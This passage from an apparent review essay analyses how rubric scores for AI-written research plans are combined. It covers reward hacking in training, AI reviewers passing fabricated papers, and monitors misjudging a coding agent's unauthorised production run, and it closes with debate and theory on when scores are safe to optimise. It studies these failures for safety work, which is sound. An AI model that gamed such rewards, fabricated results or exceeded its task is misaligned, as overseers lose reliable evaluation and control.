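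Strict marking within items appeared to help. The smaller model satisfied 29.7% of items when Goel and colleagues trained it with a grader that applied the seven guidelines, but 19.8% when the grader checked only whether a plan addressed each item. This comparison favours the stricter version, because Claude graded both under the strict rule.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original model's. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two.

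The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on both soundness and likely results, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. For feasibility, experts looked for plans without unnecessary steps or complexity. They still preferred the model's plans overall, so they let better science make up for extra complexity. This is reasonable for a draft, since a researcher can remove unnecessary steps more easily than fix an unsound experiment. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which would work.

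The weakness in feasibility probably came from the grader. During training, the frozen copy gave the plans rising marks for saving cost and effort, while Claude's marks on the same guideline fell. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results. Clear, separate marks for each criterion helped them find the problem, but an error in one of those marks had already affected what the model learned.

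### What PaperGym changed

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, argue that many existing rubrics award marks for restating the question. They asked an AI model which criteria it could infer from the research question alone, and the share was 31.3% in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning dataset. *PaperGym* takes each question from a paper's goal and background and bases the reference answer on the paper's method and experimental design, which reduced the share to 3.7%. However, some of the overlap in the older dataset is useful, because a plan that ignores the constraints in the question is a bad plan. About half the items in Goel and colleagues' example rubric check whether the plan follows those constraints.

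Wang and colleagues also changed how the marks combine. The grader still passes or fails each of the ten specific criteria, and should fail a criterion if the plan has an obvious methodological flaw there. But it now marks the seven general guidelines separately, for the plan as a whole. The average for the specific criteria makes up 70% of the reward and the average for the guidelines the other 30%. Failing one specific criterion therefore costs 7 percentage points, and failing the guideline on overlooked flaws costs about 4. A plan that fails only these two, because its central experiment is unsound, still scores 89%, almost the same as under the earlier rule.

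The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows how training on such an average can affect soundness. Wang and colleagues first trained it to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then trained it with the combined score as a reward. They used three AI judges to compare plans from the original model and from the model after each stage, on research goals from Goel and colleagues' dataset.

| Criterion | Win rate before reward training | Win rate after reward training |
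|---|---|---|
| Fit with the research goal | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Novelty | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Quality of execution | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Expected impact | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |

Wang and colleagues give two explanations. First, about 64% of their specific criteria concern the novelty of the method, so training rewarded novelty most. Second, the model learned to hack the reward by writing longer, more complicated plans that matched more criteria. Its rubric score on the same dataset rose from 6.8% to 8.4% during reward training, although the judges' overall preference for its plans fell. The plain average of the five separate win rates also rose, from 69.3% to 70.2%, because the gain in novelty outweighed the loss of soundness.

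## Whether AI judges let a serious flaw change the score

A scoring rule can only act on a flaw that affects the marks. A serious flaw may leave an AI judge's marks unchanged because the judge misses it, or because the judge names it in the review but still gives roughly the score the work would have earned without it. A more capable judge, or more evidence for it to read, may help with missed flaws. If the judge has already found the flaw, the developer needs to change how the score is calculated.

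### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run. The papers used five kinds of deception, separately or together. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper from its text alone, and a paper passed if their average overall score was high enough. *BadScientist* set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The stricter mark, 7, best reproduced the conference's 32% acceptance rate. Real papers that reached the looser mark, 6.67, had at least an even chance of acceptance.

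| Type of fabrication | Passed, stricter mark | Passed, looser mark | Flagged by at least one reviewer | Share of o3's flagged papers that it still scored as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67% | 82% | 40% | 33% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% | 26% |
| Elaborate invented statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% | 52% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% | 41% |
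| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% | 30% |

Even at the stricter mark, each type of fabricated paper passed at least as often as the conference accepts real submissions. AI reviewers made these decisions, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out, so the results don't show how many fabricated papers a real conference would accept.

Depending on the type of fabrication, no reviewer raised an integrity concern about 48% to 69% of the papers. Reviewers also often gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged. The share ranged from 0% to 100% by model and type of fabrication, but these extremes mean little because they come from o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which flagged only 1% to 8% of papers. The percentages imply that the 0% comes from a single paper and each 100% from two to five. The figures for o3 are more reliable because it flagged about 180 papers in total. It gave roughly a third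 of them an accepting score. Some of its concerns may have been mild, since the analysis recorded only whether a review raised an integrity concern, not how serious it was.

Averaging across reviewers further reduces a flag's effect on the score. If o3 flags possible fabrication and gives a paper 5, while the other two reviewers flag nothing and each give it 8, the mean is 7 and the paper passes.

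### Tying the flag to the score

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication as they reviewed a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra passes may have been real papers that deserved them. Still, at least 30% of the papers must have both drawn a concern and passed, because the two shares add up to 130%.

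Jiang and colleagues concluded that asking for more vigilance is not enough, because the concern has too little influence on the score. They recommend not accepting a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. *The Confident Liar* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea when scoring the reasoning of AI systems that debate one another. The judge gives 1 to 3 points on each of three criteria, but the total becomes zero if the judge reports a critical issue, such as invented evidence.

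An automatic veto can't be more accurate than the flags that trigger it, and these flags were poor. The table shows how often each reviewer formally labelled a paper a fabrication risk, either as part of a review or as its only task.

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with review | 82% | 45% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, with review | 0% | 8% |
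| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, with review | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% |

If 20 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated and o3 checked every submission while reviewing, a veto would stop about 16 fabricated papers and 440 real ones. A flagged paper would have less than a 4% chance of being fabricated, so rejecting it outright would make sense only if accepting a fabricated paper did at least about 27 times as much harm as accepting a real one did good. A senior reviewer who could override flags would avoid most of the wrongful rejections but would have to examine nearly half of all submissions. Requiring a second judge to confirm each flag usually reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. With o4-mini or GPT-4.1 as the second judge, no fabricated papers would be caught, because neither model flagged any while reviewing.

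A safeguard that takes less work is to check whether the judge's score fits its own explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes instructions for a second AI model that does this. The explanation must support every required part of a criterion to justify a pass, while one missing or contradicted part is enough to justify a fail. This check could catch a score that doesn't reflect a flaw mentioned in the explanation, but not a flaw the judge missed.

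### Retests with newer judges

The AI models used as reviewers in *BadScientist* date from early 2025. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, on 60 recent papers. One version of each paper had five numbers in the text changed to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of these versions quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the original papers included a matching number by coincidence. Yet the score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between the scores from two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

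A small penalty may be reasonable for these errors, since an author can correct a wrong number in minutes and the correct value was still available elsewhere in the paper. When Nguyen and Bagci instead removed the experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. These responses are harder to defend, because an experimental paper without any experimental evidence has a decisive flaw. The main test compared wrong numbers with missing ones, and Nguyen and Bagci had planned to count a reviewer in it only if removing the evidence lowered its score by at least 10 points. No reviewer met that condition, so the main test was inconclusive.

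A check that doesn't use the score had more success. An AI writer attaches a short program to each number it types, and the check reruns the program on the raw data. Sonnet revised 24 papers, most of which contained six planted errors. An average of 3.1 errors per paper remained with no check, and 3.0 when Sonnet could choose whether to run it. None remained when the check ran automatically after every edit and reported the correct value. A new AI reviewer gave the corrected papers almost the same scores as those that still contained errors. The check doesn't test whether the program calculates what the sentence describes, so it can block wrong arithmetic but not an unsound method.

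Newer judges still give good scores to papers with invented results. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written papers with human-written ones on the same topics, using GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To save money, the AI author predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, although Li and colleagues limited the predicted gains to the size of those in the matching human papers. GPT-5.5 still scored the AI-written papers significantly higher, while human reviewers did not prefer them. A reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to tell that the results are predictions, so GPT-5.5 more likely missed the flaw than noticed and ignored it.

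### Flaws that judges miss

How many flaws an AI judge finds depends heavily on the kind of flaw. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The models caught every error in the first set because the errors were so basic, and making the test harder required deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. Different models tended to catch different errors, which is a reason to use more than one model.

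Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and graded each by how closely it was connected to a main claim. Their best system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in the main claims when it could write four reviews of each paper, and a smaller share of those further from the main claims. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it identified the stated error in only 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar concern counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas Teo and colleagues had designed the system for machine learning, and some withdrawal notices were vague. Even so, detection rates for planted errors may greatly overstate those for real ones.

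Telling the judge to look for errors helps a little. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models on 165 conference submissions. The models found 12% of the verified errors, and 22% when given a one-sentence instruction to verify the work. When they were also given the papers' figures, they gave higher scores but found fewer errors. When they also made editorial decisions, every decision matched the one produced by averaging the scores, so the written criticisms had no separate influence.

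Giving the judge records of how the work was done may help more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues in which audits of AI-produced research were 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with records of the workflow. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the test set was balanced. A funder or safety reviewer who wants to veto unsound work should ask for the code, data and logs as well as the finished document.

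### Disagreement about severity

A judge that notices a flaw can still misjudge how serious it is. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, Apollo Research (2026) asked 16 models to grade 2,904 records of AI coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe). Most of the models' disagreements were small, but some were large. In one such case, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, so the harm was minor.

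| Judge | Unauthorised production run (reference score 8) | Public token saved in a file (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the unauthorised run but gave it a 2 because the bug fix worked and nothing broke. Scoring this way lets a good outcome offset a dangerous action within a single score. If a score of 7 triggered a veto, Sonnet 4.6 would allow both actions and GPT-5.5 would stop both.

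Over the whole dataset, the best judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, so the stronger models were good at finding the worst cases. The reference scores came from a group of AI models that knew which failure had been planted, so the correlation measures agreement with that group. Apollo Research's researchers agreed with the group in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Even if a judge ranks cases well, the cut-off has to suit that judge, and a developer that changes judges without changing the cut-off may change which cases are vetoed. Apollo also found that averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition doesn't remove a model's bias.

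Similar leniency appears in the marking of mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models use a step-by-step rubric to mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students. The models were wrong by two or more points on 26% to 49% of the answers. When a second person marked 50 of them, no score differed from the first person's by that much. Mao and colleagues examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors and attributed 41% to misjudged severity. In these cases, the model often gave credit for work that followed a calculation error when the rubric gave none. Another 31% involved gaps in logic that the human markers penalised more heavily than the model did. All four models were more accurate on AI-written solutions, which is somewhat reassuring for judging AI-written plans, but Gemini was still wrong by at least two points on 13% of those solutions.

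Marking each criterion separately may not help if the judge relies on its general impression of the answer. In a test reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion but left the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but Gemma did so in only 17% of cases and LLaMA in only 32%. Developers can run the same test on a proposed veto before relying on it.

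### Reviewing assurance cases

Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about security and reliability. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four published assurance cases on four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence are clear, the structure is correct, the case is complete and unambiguous, and the argument is convincing. The scale ran from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for one too flawed to support certification.

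The average marks were all between 2.5 and 3.75. Two of the cases had obvious gaps. One, for a pump that delivers painkillers, gave no evidence for its claim that the risk of an overdose had been reduced. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the gap and suggested adding test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash also pointed it out, but wrongly reported that a second claim with the same label lacked evidence. All four models missed some unsupported claims.

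If the pump were being considered for approval, the unsupported claim would justify a veto. The average marks don't show whether the models treated it that way. An average of 3 could mean that every case received a 3, or that the two incomplete cases received a 5 and the other two a 1. Agreement between the models was close to what chance would produce, from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure can be low even when marks differ by only a point, if most marks fall on the same few values. The models are also old now. The results support using AI reviews to find possible gaps for a person to check, but not using the average mark to approve a case.

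### Comparing whole documents

Some evidence suggests that judges recognise quality better by comparing whole documents than by adding up marks. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal documents for 30 tasks. They had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, so the documents had an intended order. Lawyers who compared two documents chose the one from the higher level 67% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time. Rankings that combined the lawyers' judgments on each task had an average correlation with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. A comparison also took about 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

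Eight AI judges also did better when they compared documents. About three quarters of the lawyers' marks on individual criteria were the same for documents of different quality, so rubric scores often didn't reflect the difference. With GPT-5.4 as judge, deductions for faults offset the extra points that better documents earned, and removing the deductions made the ranking much more accurate. A penalty meant to make flaws count can therefore make scores less accurate if the judge applies it badly.

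Length explains much of the advantage of comparisons. The better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the 67% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too large, because a thorough legal document often needs more words, and rubric scores may benefit from length too.

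The study also included no document with an otherwise excellent argument and one fatal error. Its three levels differed in depth, precision and several other qualities at once. In a pilot by Nguyen and Bagci, an AI judge that saw the original and altered versions of a paper side by side usually preferred the original, but a reviewer rarely has a correct copy to compare against. A comparison also shows only which document is better, even when both are safety cases that rest on a false claim and neither should pass.

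### Debate, and flaws that nobody can locate

Debate between AI models lets one faulty step decide the result without any scoring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which two AI systems dispute an answer and repeatedly narrow the dispute to a smaller part of the argument. A person then judges only the final question.

Suppose an AI-written report concludes that a new training method halved the rate at which a model lies. The opposing system accepts the data and the arithmetic but disputes the comparison between the old and new models. The dispute narrows to whether both models answered the same questions, which a person can check in the records. If they did not, the judge rules against the report, however good its other steps are. This works like a weakest-link rule, except that the judge doesn't have to score every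 step and relies on the opposing system to find the weak one.

In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on an error that would take more computation to locate than either debating system can manage. Suppose the opponent can detect that one of 1,000 steps is wrong, but all of them look equally plausible. If it has to challenge a single step, it has a 99.9% chance of picking a sound one and losing the debate. A veto that requires the judge to identify a specific defect has the same weakness. Reviewers should therefore also be able to reject an argument when there is strong evidence that its conclusion is false, even if they can't say which step is wrong.

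Buhl and colleagues base their proposal on a newer method, prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The estimator can then express doubt without locating the error. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9%, the chance that they are all true is 37%. The two systems' rewards should make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

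The method also assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer much. Long chains can easily break this assumption. Raising each probability in the example from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that every step is true from 37% to 90%. When the assumption fails, the method gives no answer, which avoids a false approval but is little help to someone who needs a decision.

Debate also has limits as a safeguard against rare, severe flaws. Buhl and colleagues aim to limit the share of wrong answers, so their main argument covers only uses in which a few wrong answers do little harm. The argument also needs evidence that the systems are not deliberately withholding good counterarguments, and nobody yet knows how to get this evidence reliably. In experiments so far, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when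 debaters and judges had much the same information.

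## What each rule rewards in a model trained on it

When a judge's marks are used to train the model as well as to decide whether a plan passes, the rule for combining them influences every plan the model writes afterwards. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so it is useful to compare the rules by how much the score rises per unit of improvement on one criterion while the other marks stay fixed. This is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that criterion's mark.

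### The return on one criterion

Under the weighted mean, a one-unit improvement in quality on a criterion raises the reward by that criterion's weight, wᵢ, whatever the other marks are. Better presentation adds as much to a plan with a worthless method as to one with a sound method. The actual gain may differ from the weight, because a judge's marks can respond strongly to one criterion and weakly to another, an imbalance that Fan and colleagues measured. The gain also depends on the length of the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) normalises the weighted sum to make rewards comparable across prompts, so one of twenty equally weighted items adds half as much as one of ten.

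Under the product rule, raising one mark by a unit raises the score by the product of the other marks. If the method scores zero, better presentation adds nothing until the method improves. The geometric mean behaves similarly. Raising mark xᵢ increases the score at a rate of wᵢG/xᵢ, where wᵢ is the criterion's weight and G is the current score, so with equal weights, improving the lowest mark raises the score fastest.

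Under the minimum rule, a model can raise its score only by improving its lowest mark. Once that mark reaches the next lowest, the model must improve both to raise the score further. A conjunctive rule gives no reward until the work meets every condition. It then gives the full reward, and further improvement adds nothing.

Plan A, with four marks of 0.9 and one of 0.2, shows how far apart the returns can be.

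| Rule | Return on the mark of 0.2 | Return on a mark of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0 |
| Every mark must reach 0.5 | 0, then the whole reward at 0.5 | 0 |

Several published training rewards combine these patterns. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, keeps the weighted sum for good qualities but removes all credit, including credit for a correct final answer, if the judge confirms a listed pitfall. *MetaRubric* (2026) scores each criterion by the lowest of several assessments, then takes a weighted sum of the criteria. Raising one assessment of a criterion therefore earns nothing while another is lower, but a strong criterion can still make up for a weak one.

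The essential criteria that Yu and colleagues use give zero reward to answers of widely varying quality, because partial scores on two of them are enough to trigger a veto. An answer that scores 0.4 on two essential criteria gets zero, and it still gets zero if both scores rise to 0.9. It earns a reward only when one of the scores reaches 1, so training may not reinforce a large improvement that stops just short of that.

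*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a plain sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. A plan might earn marks for interpreting its results cautiously without having a valid way of getting any. The proposed method uses a graph of which criteria depend on which to adjust each mark before adding them up. This limits compensation where one criterion depends on another, without making every criterion depend on all the rest, as multiplying the marks does.

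### Ten units of effort

The returns matter most when improving one criterion leaves less room for another. A plan of fixed length has only so many words, for example, and a training run has only so many steps. Suppose a model has ten units of such effort to divide between two criteria that both start at 0.2. Each unit adds 0.08 to the easy criterion or 0.04 to the hard one. If e units go to the easy criterion, the marks are

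easy = 0.2 + 0.08e
hard = 0.2 + 0.04(10 − e) = 0.6 − 0.04e

Under an equal-weight mean, each unit adds 0.04 to the score if it goes to the easy criterion and 0.02 if it goes to the hard one. The best score therefore comes from putting all ten units into the easy criterion, which gives marks of 1.0 on the easy criterion and 0.2 on the hard one.

Under the product, a unit of effort adds 0.08 times the hard mark to the score if spent on the easy part, or 0.04 times the easy mark if spent on the hard part. These gains are equal when the easy mark is twice the hard one, at 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. Under the minimum, effort goes to whichever mark is lower until both reach 0.47. Under the power mean, the best ratio of the easy mark to the hard one is 2^(1/(1 − p)) for any p below 1, if the available effort allows it.

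| Rule | Units spent on the easy criterion | Easy mark | Hard mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Power mean at p = 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Product or geometric mean | 6.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Power mean at p = −1 | 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Changing the weights of the mean doesn't produce a balanced plan. The model puts all its effort into the easy criterion until the hard one has two thirds of the weight. Above that, it puts all its effort into the hard criterion, and the marks become 0.2 and 0.6. A designer who keeps raising the hard criterion's weight to correct its neglect will see no change for a long time, and then the model will neglect the easy criterion instead.

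The effect of a veto depends on the cut-off. If both marks must reach 0.5, the model would need 3.75 units of effort for the easy criterion and 7.5 for the hard one. That total of 11.25 exceeds the 10 units it has, so every division of effort scores zero. If both marks must reach 0.4, 7.5 units are enough. A purely conjunctive rule gives the model no reason to use the remaining 2.5 units. Under a mixed rule that averages the marks of plans that pass, the model puts them into the easy criterion, which raises that mark to 0.60 and leaves the hard criterion's at 0.40.

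Which result is best depends on what the plan is for. If the easy criterion is clear writing and the hard one is valid measurement, a study with marks of 1.0 and 0.2 is well written but can't answer its question. If each criterion adds value of its own, like the countries in a survey, the mean is the better rule because it rewards concentrating on the easier criterion, which gives total marks of 1.2, compared with 0.93 under the minimum.

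### What economists found about pay for several tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employees long before language models were trained on rubrics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out that when a job has several tasks, pay for results affects how employees divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which aren't. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given students answers to statewide test questions to get a better performance rating.

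In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the effort has a personal cost. The best rate of pay for a measured task, when the other task can't be measured, is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the worker's costs, is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth 3 per unit. The net value is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so rewarding the measured task does harm. If the tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task than its own value would suggest.

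Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not its quality, and a job done with no attention to quality is worth nothing, even if it finishes on time. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put all his attention there, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

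The habits an AI model had before training on the score are a rough counterpart to that unpaid work. If no judge can mark a plan's soundness, the result suggests training only lightly on clarity and cost, or not at all, since stronger training may reduce whatever soundness the model started with. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. Goel and colleagues' 750-word limit on research plans does this, because padding takes space from the rest of the plan.

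*Adverse specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) supports strict rules when an employer needs two activities that compete for a worker's effort. It shows that the best pay scheme must make the worker treat the activities as complements, so that success in one raises the value of success in the other. Only success in both brings a large reward. Pay typically doesn't rise with every additional success, so a worker who succeeds at just one activity may gain nothing from it.

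Rewarding a model only when both tasks succeed is closely related to the product rule. If the marks in the effort example are chances of passing rather than degrees of quality, and the two outcomes are independent, a model that gets a reward of 1 for passing both and 0 otherwise has an expected reward equal to the product of the chances. The best division of effort is then 0.70 and 0.35, not the even split that the minimum produces. When results are uncertain, requiring both passes still favours the easier criterion, though much less than the mean does.

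Another proposal is to keep the scoring weights secret. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier for them, when the employer does not. They prove that no openly announced linear pay scheme can get workers of both types to put effort into both tasks, even if workers can choose from a menu of contracts. They cite the *U.S. News* law school rankings, which used published weights. Schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, and created temporary jobs to raise the share of graduates employed.

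If the employer chooses at random which task will carry the higher weight, a worker who dislikes risk will work on both to protect against a bad draw. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it gives a model no reason to hedge in this way. In the effort example, a developer could toss a coin to decide which criterion gets two thirds of the weight. Each criterion would still have half the weight on average, and all the effort would still go to the easy one. Ederer and colleagues also find that announcing the weights in advance works better when the worker's dislike of risk is too weak. An AI model trained this way will balance its effort only if the shape of the scoring rule rewards balance.

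### When a score is safe to optimise

Changing the rule can't remove the possibility of reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the proxy reward used in training with the true reward the designer cares about. They call the pair hackable if a model could change its behaviour in a way that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Their main theorem covers models that can choose actions at random with any probabilities. For these models, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all possible behaviours in the same order or one of the rewards is the same for every behaviour.

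Training on a score that ranks every plan correctly can still reward the worse model. In a hypothetical case, unsound, ordinary and excellent plans have true values of 0, 0.6 and 1, but the score gives them 0, 0.8 and 1. A model that writes an excellent plan 70% of the time and an unsound one otherwise averages 0.7 on both measures. A model that always writes ordinary plans has a true value of 0.6 but a score of 0.8, so training on the score would favor it over the first model.

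The proof extends this idea by considering every mixture of two behaviours, one that is best by both standards and one that is worst by both. For any other behaviour, one mixture matches its true value and one matches its score. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the behaviour by one standard and worse by the other, which makes the pair of standards hackable. The pair avoids this only if the two mixtures are the same for every behaviour, in which case both standards rank all behaviours alike. For single plans, the score must then equal the true value, apart from a change of scale or starting point. The argument doesn't depend on how the score combines its criteria, so it applies to the mean, the product and the minimum.

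The result is less discouraging if the model can behave in only a limited number of ways. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of behaviours (with at least two that really differ), every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking nor scores everything the same. But an unhackable proxy that ignores some, but not all, of the true reward's distinctions does not always exist. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never prefers a choice that is truly worse. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more. A rubric that leaves out several criteria can go wrong in the same way, even if every criterion it includes is a good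 one.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts even tiny losses and behaviour that training would be very unlikely to reach. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". But they cite experiments by Pan and others, who built imperfect rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting how far training optimises a learned reward, and testing the resulting model before anyone uses it. A developer who trains on a rubric can follow this advice by keeping a separate judge, or a set of expert comparisons, that never supplies the reward.

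### When nearly every attempt scores zero

The main practical drawback of a strict rule is that it may provide no training signal. If every attempt in a group scores zero under Group Relative Policy Optimization, none scores above the group average, so the algorithm does not reinforce any attempt over the others.

If an attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing each of ten pass-or-fail criteria, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that at least one passes all ten is 1.6%. The table shows the share of groups in which the attempts' scores differ under a conjunctive rule.

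| Chance of passing each criterion | Attempts that pass all ten | Groups of 16 with any difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 80% | 11% | 84% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 15% |

The weakest-link rule is therefore most informative for a model that is already fairly good. For a weaker model, an average still distinguishes a plan that meets three criteria from one that meets four, so a developer can start with the average and add the vetoes once a reasonable share of plans would pass them. When nearly every attempt passes, as at the bottom of the table, the weakest-link score again becomes less informative. The developer then needs deliberately difficult prompts to find rare flaws, since ordinary prompts will seldom produce them.

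If the marks are graded, the minimum can distinguish between some attempts that a conjunctive rule would simply fail. For example, attempts with lowest marks of 0.1 and 0.2 get different rewards. But the minimum depends only on the lowest mark. If an attempt improves greatly on nine criteria and slips slightly on the worst one, its reward falls, and training discourages the improvements along with the slip.

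### Faulty criteria and cautious plans

A badly written criterion also affects training much more under a strict rule. If one of ten equally weighted criteria wrongly fails every plan, each mean falls by 0.1, and the differences between plans in a group don't change. Under a conjunctive rule, every plan scores zero, so the model stops learning. Similarly, if a judge never gives more than 0.3 on one criterion, no plan's minimum score can exceed 0.3, however much it improves on the other criteria.

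A criterion that rewards the wrong thing does more damage than one that fails every plan. If one of ten criteria requires an irrelevant phrase, including the phrase adds 0.1 to a plan's mean score. Under a conjunctive rule, an otherwise perfect plan scores zero without it. Such criteria may be common. If each criterion has an 84% chance of being necessary, as in Goel and colleagues' rubrics, and the chances are independent, about 83% of rubrics with ten criteria would contain at least one unnecessary criterion, and a rule requiring all ten would enforce it. A developer can catch many of these errors by running each proposed veto on plans that experts have already judged to be good.

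Strict rules can also make plans bland. Suppose a safe plan scores 0.6 on all five criteria, while a bold plan has an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0.3 on each, independently. Both have an expected mean of 0.6. But the bold plan scores 0.9 on all five only once in 32 times, so its expected minimum is 0.32, against 0.6 for the safe plan. Training on the minimum would therefore strongly favour the safe plan, even if half of the bold plan's marks were excellent. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar finding that the minimum return a firm demands of its investments can affect whether cautious managers propose risky projects.

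A plan can also avoid many vetoes on specific defects by attempting very little. For example, a veto on claiming a causal effect without a comparison group doesn't apply to a plan that makes no causal claim. Dropping an unjustified claim is an improvement, but a model could learn to propose only surveys and descriptions. The score given to plans that pass the vetoes should therefore reward the importance of the question as well as the absence of faults.

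### The payoff for hiding a flaw

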